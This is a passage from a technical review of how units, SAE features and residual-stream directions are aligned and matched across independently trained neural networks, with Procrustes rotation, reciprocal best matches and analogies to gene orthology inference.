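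So it makes little sense to match individual value coordinates across models. Theus and colleagues instead compare whole heads through the products $W_Q W_K^{\mathsf T}$ and $W_V W_O$, which changes of coordinates inside a head do not affect.

### Rotating the residual stream

The argument for MDIR relied on the fact that we can rotate a transformer's residual stream without changing its output. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this on one condition, which concerns the normalisation layers. These layers rescale the stream before each block of the network reads it. One common type, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length. A rotation $Q$ doesn't change lengths, so it makes no difference whether we rotate before or after normalising:

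$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qx) = \frac{Qx}{\lVert Qx\rVert} = Q\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert} = Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$$

Each matrix that writes to the stream is then multiplied by $Q$, and each matrix that reads from it by $Q^{\mathsf T}$, which undoes the rotation. Every layer must use the same $Q$, because all layers add to the same vector. $Q$ can also be a reflection, but it can't stretch vectors, because that would change the lengths that RMSNorm divides by.

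The older LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates, and this step does depend on the axes. For example, subtracting the average of 2 from the vector $(3,1)$ gives $(1,-1)$, and a quarter turn then gives $(1,1)$. If we turn first, we get $(-1,3)$, and subtracting the average of 1 gives $(-2,2)$. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the subtraction singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by moving the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, and LayerNorm's learned scales into the matrices that read from it. This leaves RMSNorm, and the converted model computes the same function as before.

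After that conversion, a stream with 512 coordinates can be rotated through 130,816 independent angles without changing what the model does. Ashkboos and colleagues used this freedom to compress models. They rotated the signals between blocks to line up with the directions of greatest variation, then deleted the directions with the least. This removed up to 25% of Llama 2 70B's parameters while preserving 99% of its zero-shot performance.

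### Units with and without a preferred basis

A basis is a choice of axes for describing a space. The neurons in a hidden layer form a preferred basis because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Mixing two neurons before the function is therefore different from mixing them afterwards. For example, $\mathrm{relu}(1 + (-1))$ is 0, but $\mathrm{relu}(1) + \mathrm{relu}(-1)$ is 1. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the symmetries of ReLU are exactly the changes that map the set of neuron axes onto itself.

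Godfrey and colleagues also tested whether this affects how interpretable individual units are. In ResNet-50, the share of units that respond to a recognisable concept fell when they rotated the axes. In two networks without a nonlinear function at the point they examined, the share did not fall, so single neurons there were no easier to interpret than arbitrary mixtures of neurons.

The residual stream has no preferred basis in theory, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, describe evidence that some coordinates stand out in real models. They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as the cause and provisionally attributed the effect to the Adam optimiser. According to *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, rotating a network's parameters before training and rotating them back afterwards changes the resulting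 model with Adam, but not with plain gradient descent. However, finding special axes in both models doesn't show which axis in A corresponds to which in B.

Neurons can be treated as the same up to order and scale, and a researcher can search a finite list for a neuron's partner, but there is no such list for a direction in the residual stream. Suppose the direction for legal contracts is $(1,0)$ in model A and $(0.6,0.8)$ in model B. We can't tell whether these directions match until we know how B's axes are turned relative to A's, and the same would be true if both were $(1,0)$. Any claim that two directions match therefore depends on the alignment used.

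A gene's position is a physical fact, so two laboratories that correctly sequence the same chromosome will find the same gene order. A changed order is evidence that some event rearranged the chromosome. Two neural networks can differ in the order of their neurons or the rotation of their residual streams without any such event.

### Orthogonal Procrustes alignment

To find the rotation between two residual streams, researchers can run the same text through both models. Let each row of the matrix $A$ hold model A's activations on one token, with the average subtracted, and let the same row of $B$ hold model B's activations on that token. The orthogonal Procrustes problem, which MDIR solves for token vectors, is to find the rotation or reflection that brings $B$ as close as possible to $A$:

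$$R = \underset{O^{\mathsf T}O = I}{\arg\min}\ \lVert BO - A\rVert_F$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. There is an exact solution. Rotation does not change the overall size of $B$, so minimising the distance amounts to maximising the overlap $\mathrm{Tr}(O^{\mathsf T}B^{\mathsf T}A)$. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, writes $B^{\mathsf T}A = U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$, where $U$ and $V$ are rotations and $\Sigma$ holds non-negative numbers on its diagonal. The overlap is greatest when

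$$R = UV^{\mathsf T}$$

The alignment relies on the shared text to determine which rows belong together. The method cannot stretch or bend anything, so two directions at right angles in model B stay at right angles after alignment.

Theus and colleagues applied the same formula to weights and found that the rotation matters in practice. They averaged pairs of separately trained models after various alignments and measured the loss barrier, the largest rise in loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. For two small GPT-2-style language models, the barrier was 4.35 without alignment. Learned reorderings alone lowered it to 1.58, and allowing a rotation of the residual stream lowered it to 0.41. For small vision transformers, the barrier disappeared. These results are evidence about whole models and don't show that each unit has a partner.

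There is evidence that many neurons have no exact counterpart in a separately trained network. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another trained from a different seed, allowing only reordering and rescaling of the neurons in between. At most layers accuracy fell by less than about 10%, but a general linear map did clearly better, so the neurons of one network are not simply shuffled copies of the other's.

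### Applying one model's features to another

McCann (2026) tested Procrustes alignment on SAE features in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. If a feature dictionary fitted to model A describes model B's activations after a rotation, researchers may not have to fit a new dictionary to B.

McCann used two sets of models. The first was ten tiny transformers with 104,000 parameters each, trained to track nested brackets of three types. Five shared the same frozen input and output weights, and the other five shared no weights. The second set was nine published versions of Pythia-70m, each trained from a different seed. Pythia-70m is a smaller relative of Pythia-160M and has 512 residual coordinates. McCann fitted an SAE to one model, applied it unchanged to the others, then applied it again after rotating their activations with $R$.

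The score is explained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The ranges below cover different points in the residual stream, excluding the input for the toy models.

| | Toy, shared input and output weights | Toy, nothing shared | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, raw | Below 0 everywhere | −1.53 to −0.58 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
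| Explained variance, rotated | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Distance of $R$ from no rotation | 9.4 to 10.7 | 10.80 to 11.25 | 31.99 on average |
| Distance expected of a random rotation | 11.31 | 11.31 | 32.00 |

Without rotation, the SAE usually did worse than predicting the average, and from Pythia's third layer onwards it always did. Applying the rotation, a single matrix multiplication, fixed this. On the toy models with shared weights, it brought the score to within 0.025 of what the SAE achieved on the model it was trained on.

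#### How random the rotation is

McCann concludes that $R$ is statistically indistinguishable from a uniformly random rotation, which is roughly what one would expect if the models start in random orientations and training largely preserves them. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, and McCann asks for scrutiny of this claim in particular in a blog post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*.

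The distance in the table is $\lVert R - I\rVert_F$, and its square equals $2d - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}(R)$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. A random rotation has a trace near zero, which gives a distance of about $\sqrt{2d}$, or 32 for Pythia. Any rotation whose diagonal entries roughly cancel gives the same distance, including a shuffle that leaves no coordinate in its place. McCann therefore also compared the eigenvalues of $R$, which give the angles through which it turns different planes, with those of random rotations. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, found no difference in any of 56 cases, with $p$ about 1.000 each time. However, the test assumes independent observations, and the eigenvalues of a single random rotation are not independent. They are spaced very evenly, which pushes $p$ towards 1. A shuffle that moves all 512 coordinates round in one cycle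 also has evenly spaced eigenvalues, so it would pass the test too.

McCann has better evidence that $R$ is not a shuffle of coordinates. The permutation closest to $R$ was at a distance of 29.6, about the same as the distance between a random matrix and its closest permutation. This corresponds to a trace of about 74, compared with the roughly 205 that Zhang and Goldstein's figures suggest for related models of this width. Theus and colleagues estimated their rotation from weights instead of activations and also found its angles spread almost evenly. Part of the apparent randomness may still come from the fitting. Activations before Pythia's first layer vary in only a few directions, so the data leave much of $R$ undetermined.

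#### Reconstruction without matching features

A high score after rotation may come mostly from lining up the broad shape of two clouds of activations, so it may not show that the features have carried over. In one of McCann's controls, the SAE reconstructed random noise with the same average and covariance as the toy's activations, and the explained variance was 0.94 to 0.98. Covariance records only how pairs of coordinates vary together, and the noise contains no brackets. McCann cites this result to show how badly the unrotated transfer failed, but the rotated score, 0.976 to 0.990, is barely above it.

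A stricter test is whether each feature is active on the same inputs in both models. McCann ran the same text through two Pythia models, applied one SAE to both, and correlated the strength of each feature across tokens. Without rotation, the average correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.08 across layers. With rotation, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.44, and the share of features with a correlation above 0.5 ranged from 15% to 51%. On the toy models with shared weights, the average reached 0.27 to 0.74. The improvement is large enough that rotation clearly recovers something about individual features, but a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. McCann attributes the rest to a smaller difference between the models that no rotation can remove.

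#### Decoder vectors that match too well

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each Pythia model and compared the SAEs' decoder vectors without rotating them, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a match with a similarity above 0.5, and the average similarity of the best match was between 0.91 and 0.93. McCann interprets this to mean that the decoders agree but the encoder, the part of the SAE that computes how active each feature is, fails.

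These numbers seem inconsistent with models that are randomly rotated relative to each other. An SAE reconstructs activations from its decoder vectors, so if model B's activations were a random rotation of model A's, the decoder vectors of B's SAE should be rotated too. Among 4,096 random directions in a 512-dimensional space, the closest to any given vector would usually have a cosine similarity with it below 0.2.

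The SAEs may match because they all started from the same random weights and their decoder vectors did not move far during training. The match would then come from the SAEs and reveal little about the models. This is a conjecture, because neither McCann's main text nor the appendices give the initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, show that initial weights can matter a great deal. They trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different initial weights, and only 30% of the features were shared. It would be odd for SAEs on different models to agree so much better than that. Retraining McCann's SAEs from different initial weights would test this explanation.

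#### Weights, checkpoints and steering

McCann also tried to align the weights themselves in the toy models with shared input and output weights, searching over head order, changes of basis inside heads, neuron order and scale, and rotation of the residual stream. Most pairs behaved almost identically, but the worst-matching weight matrix had a mean squared difference of 0.26 to 0.30, against McCann's preset threshold of 0.001. The search recovered an almost exact match when aligning a model with itself. McCann then used one model to predict how much another model's performance would drop when each of its ten components was replaced with that component's average output. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69. Similar behaviour and alignable activations evidently don't guarantee that corresponding parts matter equally.

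Alignment can also be necessary within a single training run. McCann fitted an SAE to one Pythia model at step 3,000 and applied it at step 143,000. The explained variance was −0.86 before rotation and 0.73 after. The distance of $R$ from the identity was 16.81, about half the distance between seeds, which corresponds to a trace of 371 out of a possible 512. Most of the original orientation had survived, as expected for two checkpoints from the same run, but not enough for the SAE to work without rotation. McCann tested only one model at one layer and calls this result the most doubtful part of the study.

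Steering is a more direct test of whether a direction has the same effect in another model. A researcher subtracts the average activation on one class of inputs from the average on another, such as negative from positive sentences, and adds the result to the model's activations to change its output. McCann built three such vectors on one toy model and added them, without rotation, to four others with the same frozen input and output weights. The vector for nesting depth, which the shared output weights tie to a fixed direction, worked almost equally well in the other models. The vector that suppressed the signal for an invalid sequence had to be about four times as strong there. At low strength, the vector for closing brackets had no effect in its own model but cut accuracy by 18 percentage points in the others.

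In Pythia, where the seeds shared no weights, McCann tested unrotated vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers. All three changed the other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the model they came from, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the divergence measures the size of a change and not its direction, so the result does not show that a vector turns positive text negative. McCann recommends rotating the vector with $R$ first, though *Features of SAEs are universal* lists the benefit as a prediction and reports no steering results with rotated vectors.

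## Proposing one-to-one pairs

Rotating model B's activations can align them with model A's overall, but it doesn't show which unit in B, if any, corresponds to a particular unit in A. To propose individual pairs, researchers usually compare what the units respond to. One popular rule for choosing pairs is the one biologists use to propose orthologs, and it has a similar weakness in both fields.

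### Reciprocal best matches

The researcher first runs the same text or images through both models and records how active each unit is at each position. The researcher then aligns the positions, which takes some work when two language models split text into different tokens. Suppose model A splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", and model B splits it into "un" and "believable". *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) cuts the text only where both models have a boundary, which here gives "un" and "believable", and averages each unit's activations within each piece. For images, it resamples one model's grid of image patches to the resolution of the other's.

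The next step is to compute the Pearson correlation between every unit $u$ in A and every unit $v$ in B:

$$r(u,v) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{u_t-\bar u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{v_t-\bar v}{\sigma_v}$$

Here $u_t$ is the activation of $u$ at position $t$, $\bar u$ is its average, $\sigma_u$ is its standard deviation, and $T$ is the number of positions. The correlation is 1 if the two units rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Multiplying a unit's activations by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so the arbitrary scale of ReLU neurons doesn't affect the matching. Their arbitrary order doesn't affect it either, because the researcher compares every unit in one network with every unit in the other.

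Finally, the researcher keeps only the reciprocal best matches, which are pairs $(u,v)$ where $v$ is the unit in B most correlated with $u$ and $u$ is the unit in A most correlated with $v$. All other units stay unmatched.

### Reciprocal best hits in genomics

Biologists apply this rule to proteins, usually with the sequence-comparison program BLAST. *Quickly Finding Orthologs as Reciprocal Best Hits with BLAT, LAST, and UBLAST* (Ward and Moreno-Hagelsieb, 2014) describes a reciprocal best hit as two genes in different genomes whose proteins are each other's best-scoring match, and calls it a common proxy for orthology.

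*Algorithm of OMA for large-scale orthology inference* (Roth, Gonnet and Dessimoz, 2008) explains why the proxy usually works. Orthologs started to diverge when the species split, whereas paralogs from an older duplication had already been diverging by then. Human beta-globin is therefore much closer to chimpanzee beta-globin than to chimpanzee alpha-globin.

This reasoning assumes that both genomes still contain the ortholog and that similarity is a good guide to relatedness. *Best match graphs and reconciliation of gene trees with species trees* points out that the most similar gene may not be the most closely related one if paralogs evolve at different rates in different species. Raw scores can also mislead because they depend partly on protein length, so Roth and colleagues' method, OMA, uses estimated evolutionary distances instead.

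If biologists knew the true gene tree, and there had been no horizontal gene transfer between species, every pair of orthologs would be a reciprocal best match. According to *Complete Characterization of Incorrect Orthology Assignments in Best Match Graphs*, the only possible errors from pairing reciprocal best matches would then be false pairs. This guarantee depends on descent, so it doesn't apply to independently trained networks. A unit's true counterpart could easily be its second-best match, in which case this method would not pair them.

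### Correlation or decoder direction

A researcher could compare SAE features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, without using activations. This is quick when both SAEs are trained on the same model. But for separately trained models, every comparison depends on how well the researcher has aligned the residual streams.

Correlation needs no shared coordinates, so it works between models of different widths and designs, but the results depend heavily on the choice of text. A sample without contracts cannot help us match features for legal contracts, and two units that differ only on rare inputs will look the same in a small sample. Dravid and colleagues matched two language models of nearly 7 billion parameters using between a thousand and 100 million tokens. The set of pairs became steadily more stable as they added text, and they settled on 10 million tokens as a compromise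 between stability and the amount of computation.

Correlation could also miss nonlinear relationships. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) checked this in *Convergent Learning* with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's, whether or not the relationship is linear. In the first layer of their image networks, seven of the eight best-matched pairs stayed the same with this measure.

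### Best match, assignment or reciprocal match

Li and colleagues compared two ways of pairing units. The first pairs each unit in A with its best match, even if several units share a partner. The second is a one-to-one assignment that maximizes the total correlation. The Hungarian algorithm is a standard method for finding this assignment.

Suppose A has units $a_1$ and $a_2$, and B has $b_1$ and $b_2$, with these correlations:

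| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| $a_2$ | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Pairing each unit in A with its best match gives $b_1$ to both $a_1$ and $a_2$. The assignment pairs $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, because 0.70 + 0.80 is more than 0.90 + 0.10. This breaks up the strongest pair in the table, $a_1$ and $b_1$. The reciprocal rule keeps that pair and leaves the other two units unmatched.

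Assignment also pairs units that have no good match. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that represents faces with six filters and another that uses five. Five of the six may have reasonable partners, but the sixth will be paired with an almost unrelated filter. In their networks, assignment and best match agreed for most units, and where they differed, the assigned partner was often much worse. Assignment suits averaging two networks, because every neuron then needs a partner, but it is a poor basis for claiming that two particular units are the same.

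The reciprocal rule avoids forcing a partner on every feature, but it also leaves out some genuine pairs. *How far can you borrow?*, a study of transferring gene annotations between species, found the same trade-off. In every group of organisms, reciprocal best hits had higher precision but lower recall than one-way best hits. The net loss was greatest in two plants, whose genomes contain many duplicated genes.

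### Neurons shared across seeds

Li and colleagues trained four image-recognition networks that differed only in their random initial weights. They compared units in the same layer of different networks. In the first layer, the best-match correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. They concluded that networks learn some filters reliably and others only sometimes. On average, the first layer matched best and the fourth worst.

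Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, asked the same question about language models. They ran 100 million tokens through five GPT2-medium models trained from different seeds. For each of the 98,304 neurons in one model, they searched all layers of each of the other four for the best match.

The best of 98,304 correlations will be fairly high even if no neuron has a real counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them, and subtracted this baseline from the original best correlation. They called a neuron universal if the excess, averaged over the four models, was above 0.5. A neuron with an average best match of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.2 would qualify, with an excess of 0.6.

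Only 1,253 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues say that no threshold is principled, so these percentages are not a definitive count of shared neurons. Still, nearly all the neurons fell short even though the models had the same architecture and training data, which should favour matching.

The neurons that passed were also unusual in that they activated rarely but sometimes very strongly, and most had a clear interpretation. Some responded to a particular letter, one to tokens that follow a comma, and another to medical text. A follow-up study of five GPT-2 models, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked such neurons during training and found that they appeared early and that over 80% remained universal at later checkpoints.

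### SAE features in Transformer and Mamba models

Two networks may mix the same features differently in their neurons, so SAE features might match better than neurons do. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia-160M and a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. Mamba carries information along the text in a running state instead of using attention, so its parts have no obvious equivalents in a transformer. The two models used the same tokens and training text.

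Wang and colleagues fitted an SAE with 24,576 features after every layer of both models and ran a million tokens through them. For each Pythia feature, they recorded the highest correlation with any feature in any layer of Mamba. They then repeated the comparison with more similar models to estimate how much of the mismatch came from the difference in architecture.

| Comparison | Average best correlation |
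|---|---|
| Same Pythia model, SAEs with different seeds | 0.806 |
| Two Pythia models with different seeds | 0.725 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.681 |
| Pythia and a random SAE | Below 0.2 |
| Pythia neurons and Mamba neurons | 0.291 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.044 more than changing the model's seed did. More than half of the gap between 0.681 and a perfect score appeared even when only the SAE's seed changed. Matching features were also at similar relative depths. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, and a feature in Pythia's layer 4 was most likely to match one around Mamba's layer 8.

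These averages come from one-way best matches, so several Pythia features can have the same match in Mamba. They also depend on how simple the features are. Features with a correlation near 1 usually responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, while those for more abstract themes typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that two features can represent the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples. For example, a Pythia feature for types of intellectual work had a correlation of only 0.355 with a Mamba feature for words related to books, videos and events. Because of such cases, Wang and colleagues could not confidently identify any feature as specific to one architecture.

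### Matches in larger models

The largest study so far, by Dravid and colleagues (2026), matched neurons in models with up to about 30 billion parameters. It builds on *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), by some of the same researchers, which matched units across eight vision models and found around 50 shared concepts for a typical set of models and images. *Rosetta Neurons* accepted a pair if each unit was among the other's five best matches. The 2026 study requires each to be the other's single best match, and sets no minimum correlation.

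For language, Dravid and colleagues paired models of similar size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. For vision, they paired image generators with models from the OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio families, of up to about 5 billion parameters. The generators produced 50,000 images, which the other models then processed. The number of matched neurons $M$ grew with the total number of neurons $N$ as a power law:

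$$M = cN^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision, and the constant $c$ depended on the families compared. At $\alpha = 0.6$, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched neurons ($10^{0.6} \approx 4$), so the matched share of all neurons is about 40% of the smaller model's share. It would be 32% of the smaller model's share at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 50% at $\alpha = 0.7$.

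The fits are very close, with $R^2$ around 0.99, but each curve has only three to six points, and almost any simple formula will fit a smooth trend through three points. Similar exponents recur across families, which is more persuasive evidence. The exponents also changed little when Dravid and colleagues accepted more than one best match, or counted only neurons with matches in two other families. But DINOv3, a vision model whose training places extra constraints on its intermediate layers, showed no clear trend.

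The smaller GPT-2 study doesn't show the same growth. GPT2-small has about 37,000 neurons, of which 4.16%, or roughly 1,500, are universal, compared with 1,253 in GPT2-medium. Gurnee and colleagues used a strict threshold and only two sizes of GPT-2, so the results don't contradict each other, but the count of shared neurons evidently depends on the criterion.

#### Controls

A larger model has more candidate neurons, which might by itself produce more pairs. Dravid and colleagues tested this by matching untrained networks of different sizes. They found few pairs and no consistent increase with size.

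They also misaligned the inputs to trained models by shuffling the positions in one model. This left each neuron's overall range of activations intact, but the correlations now compared its response to one token with the other model's response to a different token. Only about 20 to 100 pairs remained, again with no trend.

The reciprocal rule doesn't guarantee such a low count. If the correlations were independent random numbers, each of the $N^2$ possible pairs would have a 1 in $2N-1$ chance of being the highest in both its row and its column, so the rule would pair about half the neurons. In the shuffled data, a few neurons were presumably the best match for many others, so few pairs were reciprocal. Researchers working with other models or SAE features should measure their own baseline.

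#### Features competing for neurons

Dravid and colleagues explain the shrinking share by supposing that a network has more features to represent than neurons. Each important feature is represented largely by its own neuron, while the other features are mixed together in the remaining neurons. If the same feature dominates one neuron in each model, the two neurons will be active on the same inputs. Neurons that mix many features are hard to match because each network mixes them differently.

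In the mathematical version, $s_r$ measures how well the network isolates feature $r$ in its best neuron. It is the variance in the neuron's activations due to that feature, divided by the variance due to everything else. If a feature has the same isolation $s$ in both models, and the rest of each neuron's activity is unrelated, the correlation between the two neurons is

$$r = \frac{s}{1+s}$$

An isolation of 3 gives a correlation of 0.75, and an isolation of 1 gives 0.5.

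Features are ranked by importance, with the importance of feature $r$ proportional to $r^{-\beta}$ for some $\beta$ greater than 1. The network has a total isolation budget proportional to $N$, and extra isolation helps less once a feature is already clean. The best way to spend the budget is

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0$$

with nothing for features ranked below $r_0$. The total cost grows roughly as $r_0^{\beta}$, so a budget proportional to $N$ makes $r_0$ grow as $N^{1/\beta}$. The number of features above any fixed level of isolation grows at the same rate. A $\beta$ of about 1.67 would give the exponent of 0.6.

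Dravid and colleagues did not measure $\beta$ independently, so any exponent below 1 fits the theory. The theory also counts only features above a fixed level of isolation, whereas the matching rule accepts any reciprocal pair, however weak its correlation.

The theory predicts that matched neurons should become more selective in larger models while unmatched neurons become more mixed. Both language and vision models showed this pattern. In one example, a matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B distinguished JavaScript from code in five other languages almost perfectly, with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that had also appeared to respond to JavaScript scored only 0.09. This comparison involves only two neurons, but it fits the broader trend.

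### Hidden paralogy

The reciprocal rule is least reliable when a unit's true counterpart is missing. In genomics this problem is called hidden paralogy. In sharks and chimaeras, for example, the two surviving copies of the globin-X genes look like a pair. *Inadvertent Paralog Inclusion Drives Artifactual Topologies and Timetree Estimates in Phylogenomics* attributes the problem to losses after the species split. If a copy disappeared before the split, both species inherited the same remaining gene, and the pair is orthologous.

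Fulton, Li and colleagues (2006) point out in *Improving the specificity of high-throughput ortholog prediction* that an incomplete genome has the same effect as a lost gene. The same could happen with an SAE that recovers only some of a model's features, because the counterpart might exist in the model but be missing from the dictionary.

Suppose model A has a unit for German text but none for Dutch, and model B has a unit for Dutch but none for German. Each is active on 5% of tokens, and because the languages share many words and spellings, both are active on 2% of tokens. If we treat the units as simply on or off, their correlation is

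$$r = \frac{0.02 - 0.05 \times 0.05}{0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 0.37$$

The rule pairs the two units if neither has a better match in the other model. They are not paralogs, because no duplication or loss has occurred, but the mistake is the same as when the rule pairs paralogs.

#### Thresholds and null comparisons

A minimum correlation of 0.5 would reject both the German–Dutch pair and the Mamba comparison's pair of features for intellectual works and books, which had a correlation of 0.355. A threshold can reduce the number of wrong pairs, but at this level it can't distinguish two units for related things from two imperfect units for the same thing.

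Shuffling the inputs would not expose the German–Dutch pair as a mismatch either. The two units are active together on 2% of tokens, eight times the 0.25% expected if they were unrelated. Their correlation is real, so it would disappear when the inputs were misaligned, just as it would for a correct pair. The misaligned-input control therefore shows that most matches in the large study were not due to chance, but it doesn't show how many paired the right units.

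#### A third model

Biologists can often catch hidden paralogs by bringing in another species. Roth and colleagues look for a third genome that kept both copies of the duplicated gene, which they call a "witness of non-orthology". If the two genes being compared are each clearly closer to a different copy, they are probably paralogs. Among yeasts, this test rejected about 5% of the pairs that had passed the reciprocal test. Fulton and colleagues compared each pair with a gene from a more distant species. They estimated that about 10% of reciprocal best hits between mouse and rat were false, mostly paralogs, and about 5% between two species of *Pseudomonas* bacteria.

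A third network could help in the same way. If model C has separate German and Dutch units, A's German unit and B's Dutch unit should match different units in C, which would be evidence against pairing them with each other.

The result depends on how the researcher combines the three models. In their three-family counts, Dravid and colleagues kept a neuron in one shared model if it had a match in each of the other two. With A as the shared model, its German unit would pass this test because it matches the Dutch unit in B and the German unit in C. It would fail if its partners in B and C also had to match each other. This stricter test still needs a model that has both units, so it becomes more useful as the researcher adds models.

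#### Removing the correct partner

Fulton and colleagues also tested whether their method could recognise wrong pairs when the true ortholog was missing. They removed genes from one bacterial genome and found the next-best reciprocal hit for each gene that had lost its partner. Very few of these pairs looked like typical orthologs.

A researcher could run the same test on two networks by hiding the partners of some well-matched units in B and matching again. The new matches would show how strongly units correlate when they are related but not the same. Untrained networks and shuffled inputs can't show this. If a German unit in A still matched another unit in B with a correlation of 0.37 after B's German unit was hidden, a correlation of 0.37 would be too low to count as evidence of a counterpart for units of that kind.

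## Handling duplicated and split units

A reciprocal best match gives each unit at most one partner, which causes trouble when one unit in model A corresponds to two in model B. Suppose a feature in A is active on 10% of tokens, and two features in B divide exactly those tokens between them, so that one is active on 6% of tokens and the other on 4%. Let $p$ be the share of tokens on which A's feature is active, and $q$ the share for one of B's features. If we treat features as simply on or off, their correlation is

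$$r = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}}$$

The correlation with A's feature is 0.76 for the larger of B's features and 0.61 for the smaller. The reciprocal rule keeps only the pair with the larger feature, although B's two features together match A's perfectly. The researcher would record one imperfect counterpart and wrongly conclude that the smaller feature has none. If B divided the same tokens among four equal features, each correlation would be only 0.48, and a minimum of 0.5 would reject all four.

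### Grouping genes instead of pairing them

Biologists have the same problem with genes such as insulin, where both mouse genes are co-orthologs of the human one but only one of them can be its reciprocal best hit. They solve it by sorting genes into groups. InParanoid, a program that compares two species, builds a group around each reciprocal best hit. *Humanization of yeast genes with multiple human orthologs reveals functional divergence* describes the steps:

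1. Compare every protein in one species with every protein in the other, and take the reciprocal best hits as seed pairs.
2. Compare the proteins within each species with one another.
3. Add a gene to a seed pair if it is at least as similar to the seed gene from its own species as that seed gene is to its partner in the other species.

The third step finds in-paralogs because a copy made after the species split has had less time to diverge from its original than the two species have had to diverge from each other. If human *INS* and mouse *Ins2* are the seed pair, *Ins1* should join them. Human alpha-globin should not join the human and chimpanzee beta-globins, because it is an out-paralog, and InParanoid excludes out-paralogs from the group, as *OrthoList* explains.

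InParanoid also ranks the in-paralogs in a group by their similarity to the seed, but the top-ranked copy is not always the best functional match. *Orthology confers intron position conservation* cites an analysis of 121 groups with more than one candidate. In about half of them, protein interaction data suggested a different ranking.

OrthoFinder sorts genes from many species at once into orthogroups, each containing the genes that descend from a single gene in the last common ancestor of all the species. The program first clusters genes by similarity. Emms and Kelly (2019) added a rooted tree for each cluster, which shows where genes duplicated. Emms, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the latest version, which uses these trees to correct the clusters. If a duplication is older than the last common ancestor, its two branches belong in different orthogroups, so the program splits the cluster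 there.

| Step | Program | Use with independently trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Find reciprocal best hits between species | InParanoid | Works, with correlation in place of sequence similarity |
| Add close relatives from the same species | InParanoid | Possible to compute, but the argument from time since the split no longer applies |
| Cluster genes from many species | OrthoFinder | Works with units from several models |
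| Infer a rooted tree for each cluster | OrthoFinder | Software can draw a tree from any similarities, but its branches would not record descent |
| Split clusters at old duplications | OrthoFinder | Impossible without a real tree |

On a set of expert-curated orthogroups, the latest version was 5–7% more accurate than its predecessor, which formed groups by similarity alone. Clustering by similarity evidently accounts for most of the accuracy for genes, but this is partly because similar sequences usually share an ancestor.

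InParanoid's rule for adding relatives also fails on the opening example. B's two features are never active on the same token, so their correlation is about −0.05 and the rule would not group them. A new gene copy resembles its original because each is a version of the whole gene, whereas each of these features covers a separate share of the tokens. Their decoder vectors may still point in similar directions.

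### Matching one unit to several

For networks, it makes more sense to add a feature to a group if it improves the group's overall match. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used a test of this kind within a single model in *A is for Absorption*. They predicted a known property of the input, such as a word's first letter, from the best SAE feature, then from the best two, and so on. If an extra feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as another piece of the same property.

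A researcher could run this test across models by predicting when A's feature is active. In the example, the 6% feature alone has perfect precision and a recall of 60%, which gives an F1 score of 0.75. Adding the 4% feature raises the score to 1. A large dictionary has many features to choose from, so the researcher should select the group on one sample of text and score it on another.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses optimal transport, a method for moving material from one set of places to another with the smallest total penalty. Each feature holds an amount of material proportional to its average squared activation. The penalty for moving material between two features is higher the less they are active together, and a feature's material can be split among several destinations. If the strength of activation doesn't vary, 60% of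 the material from A's feature in the example goes to the larger feature in B and 40% to the smaller.

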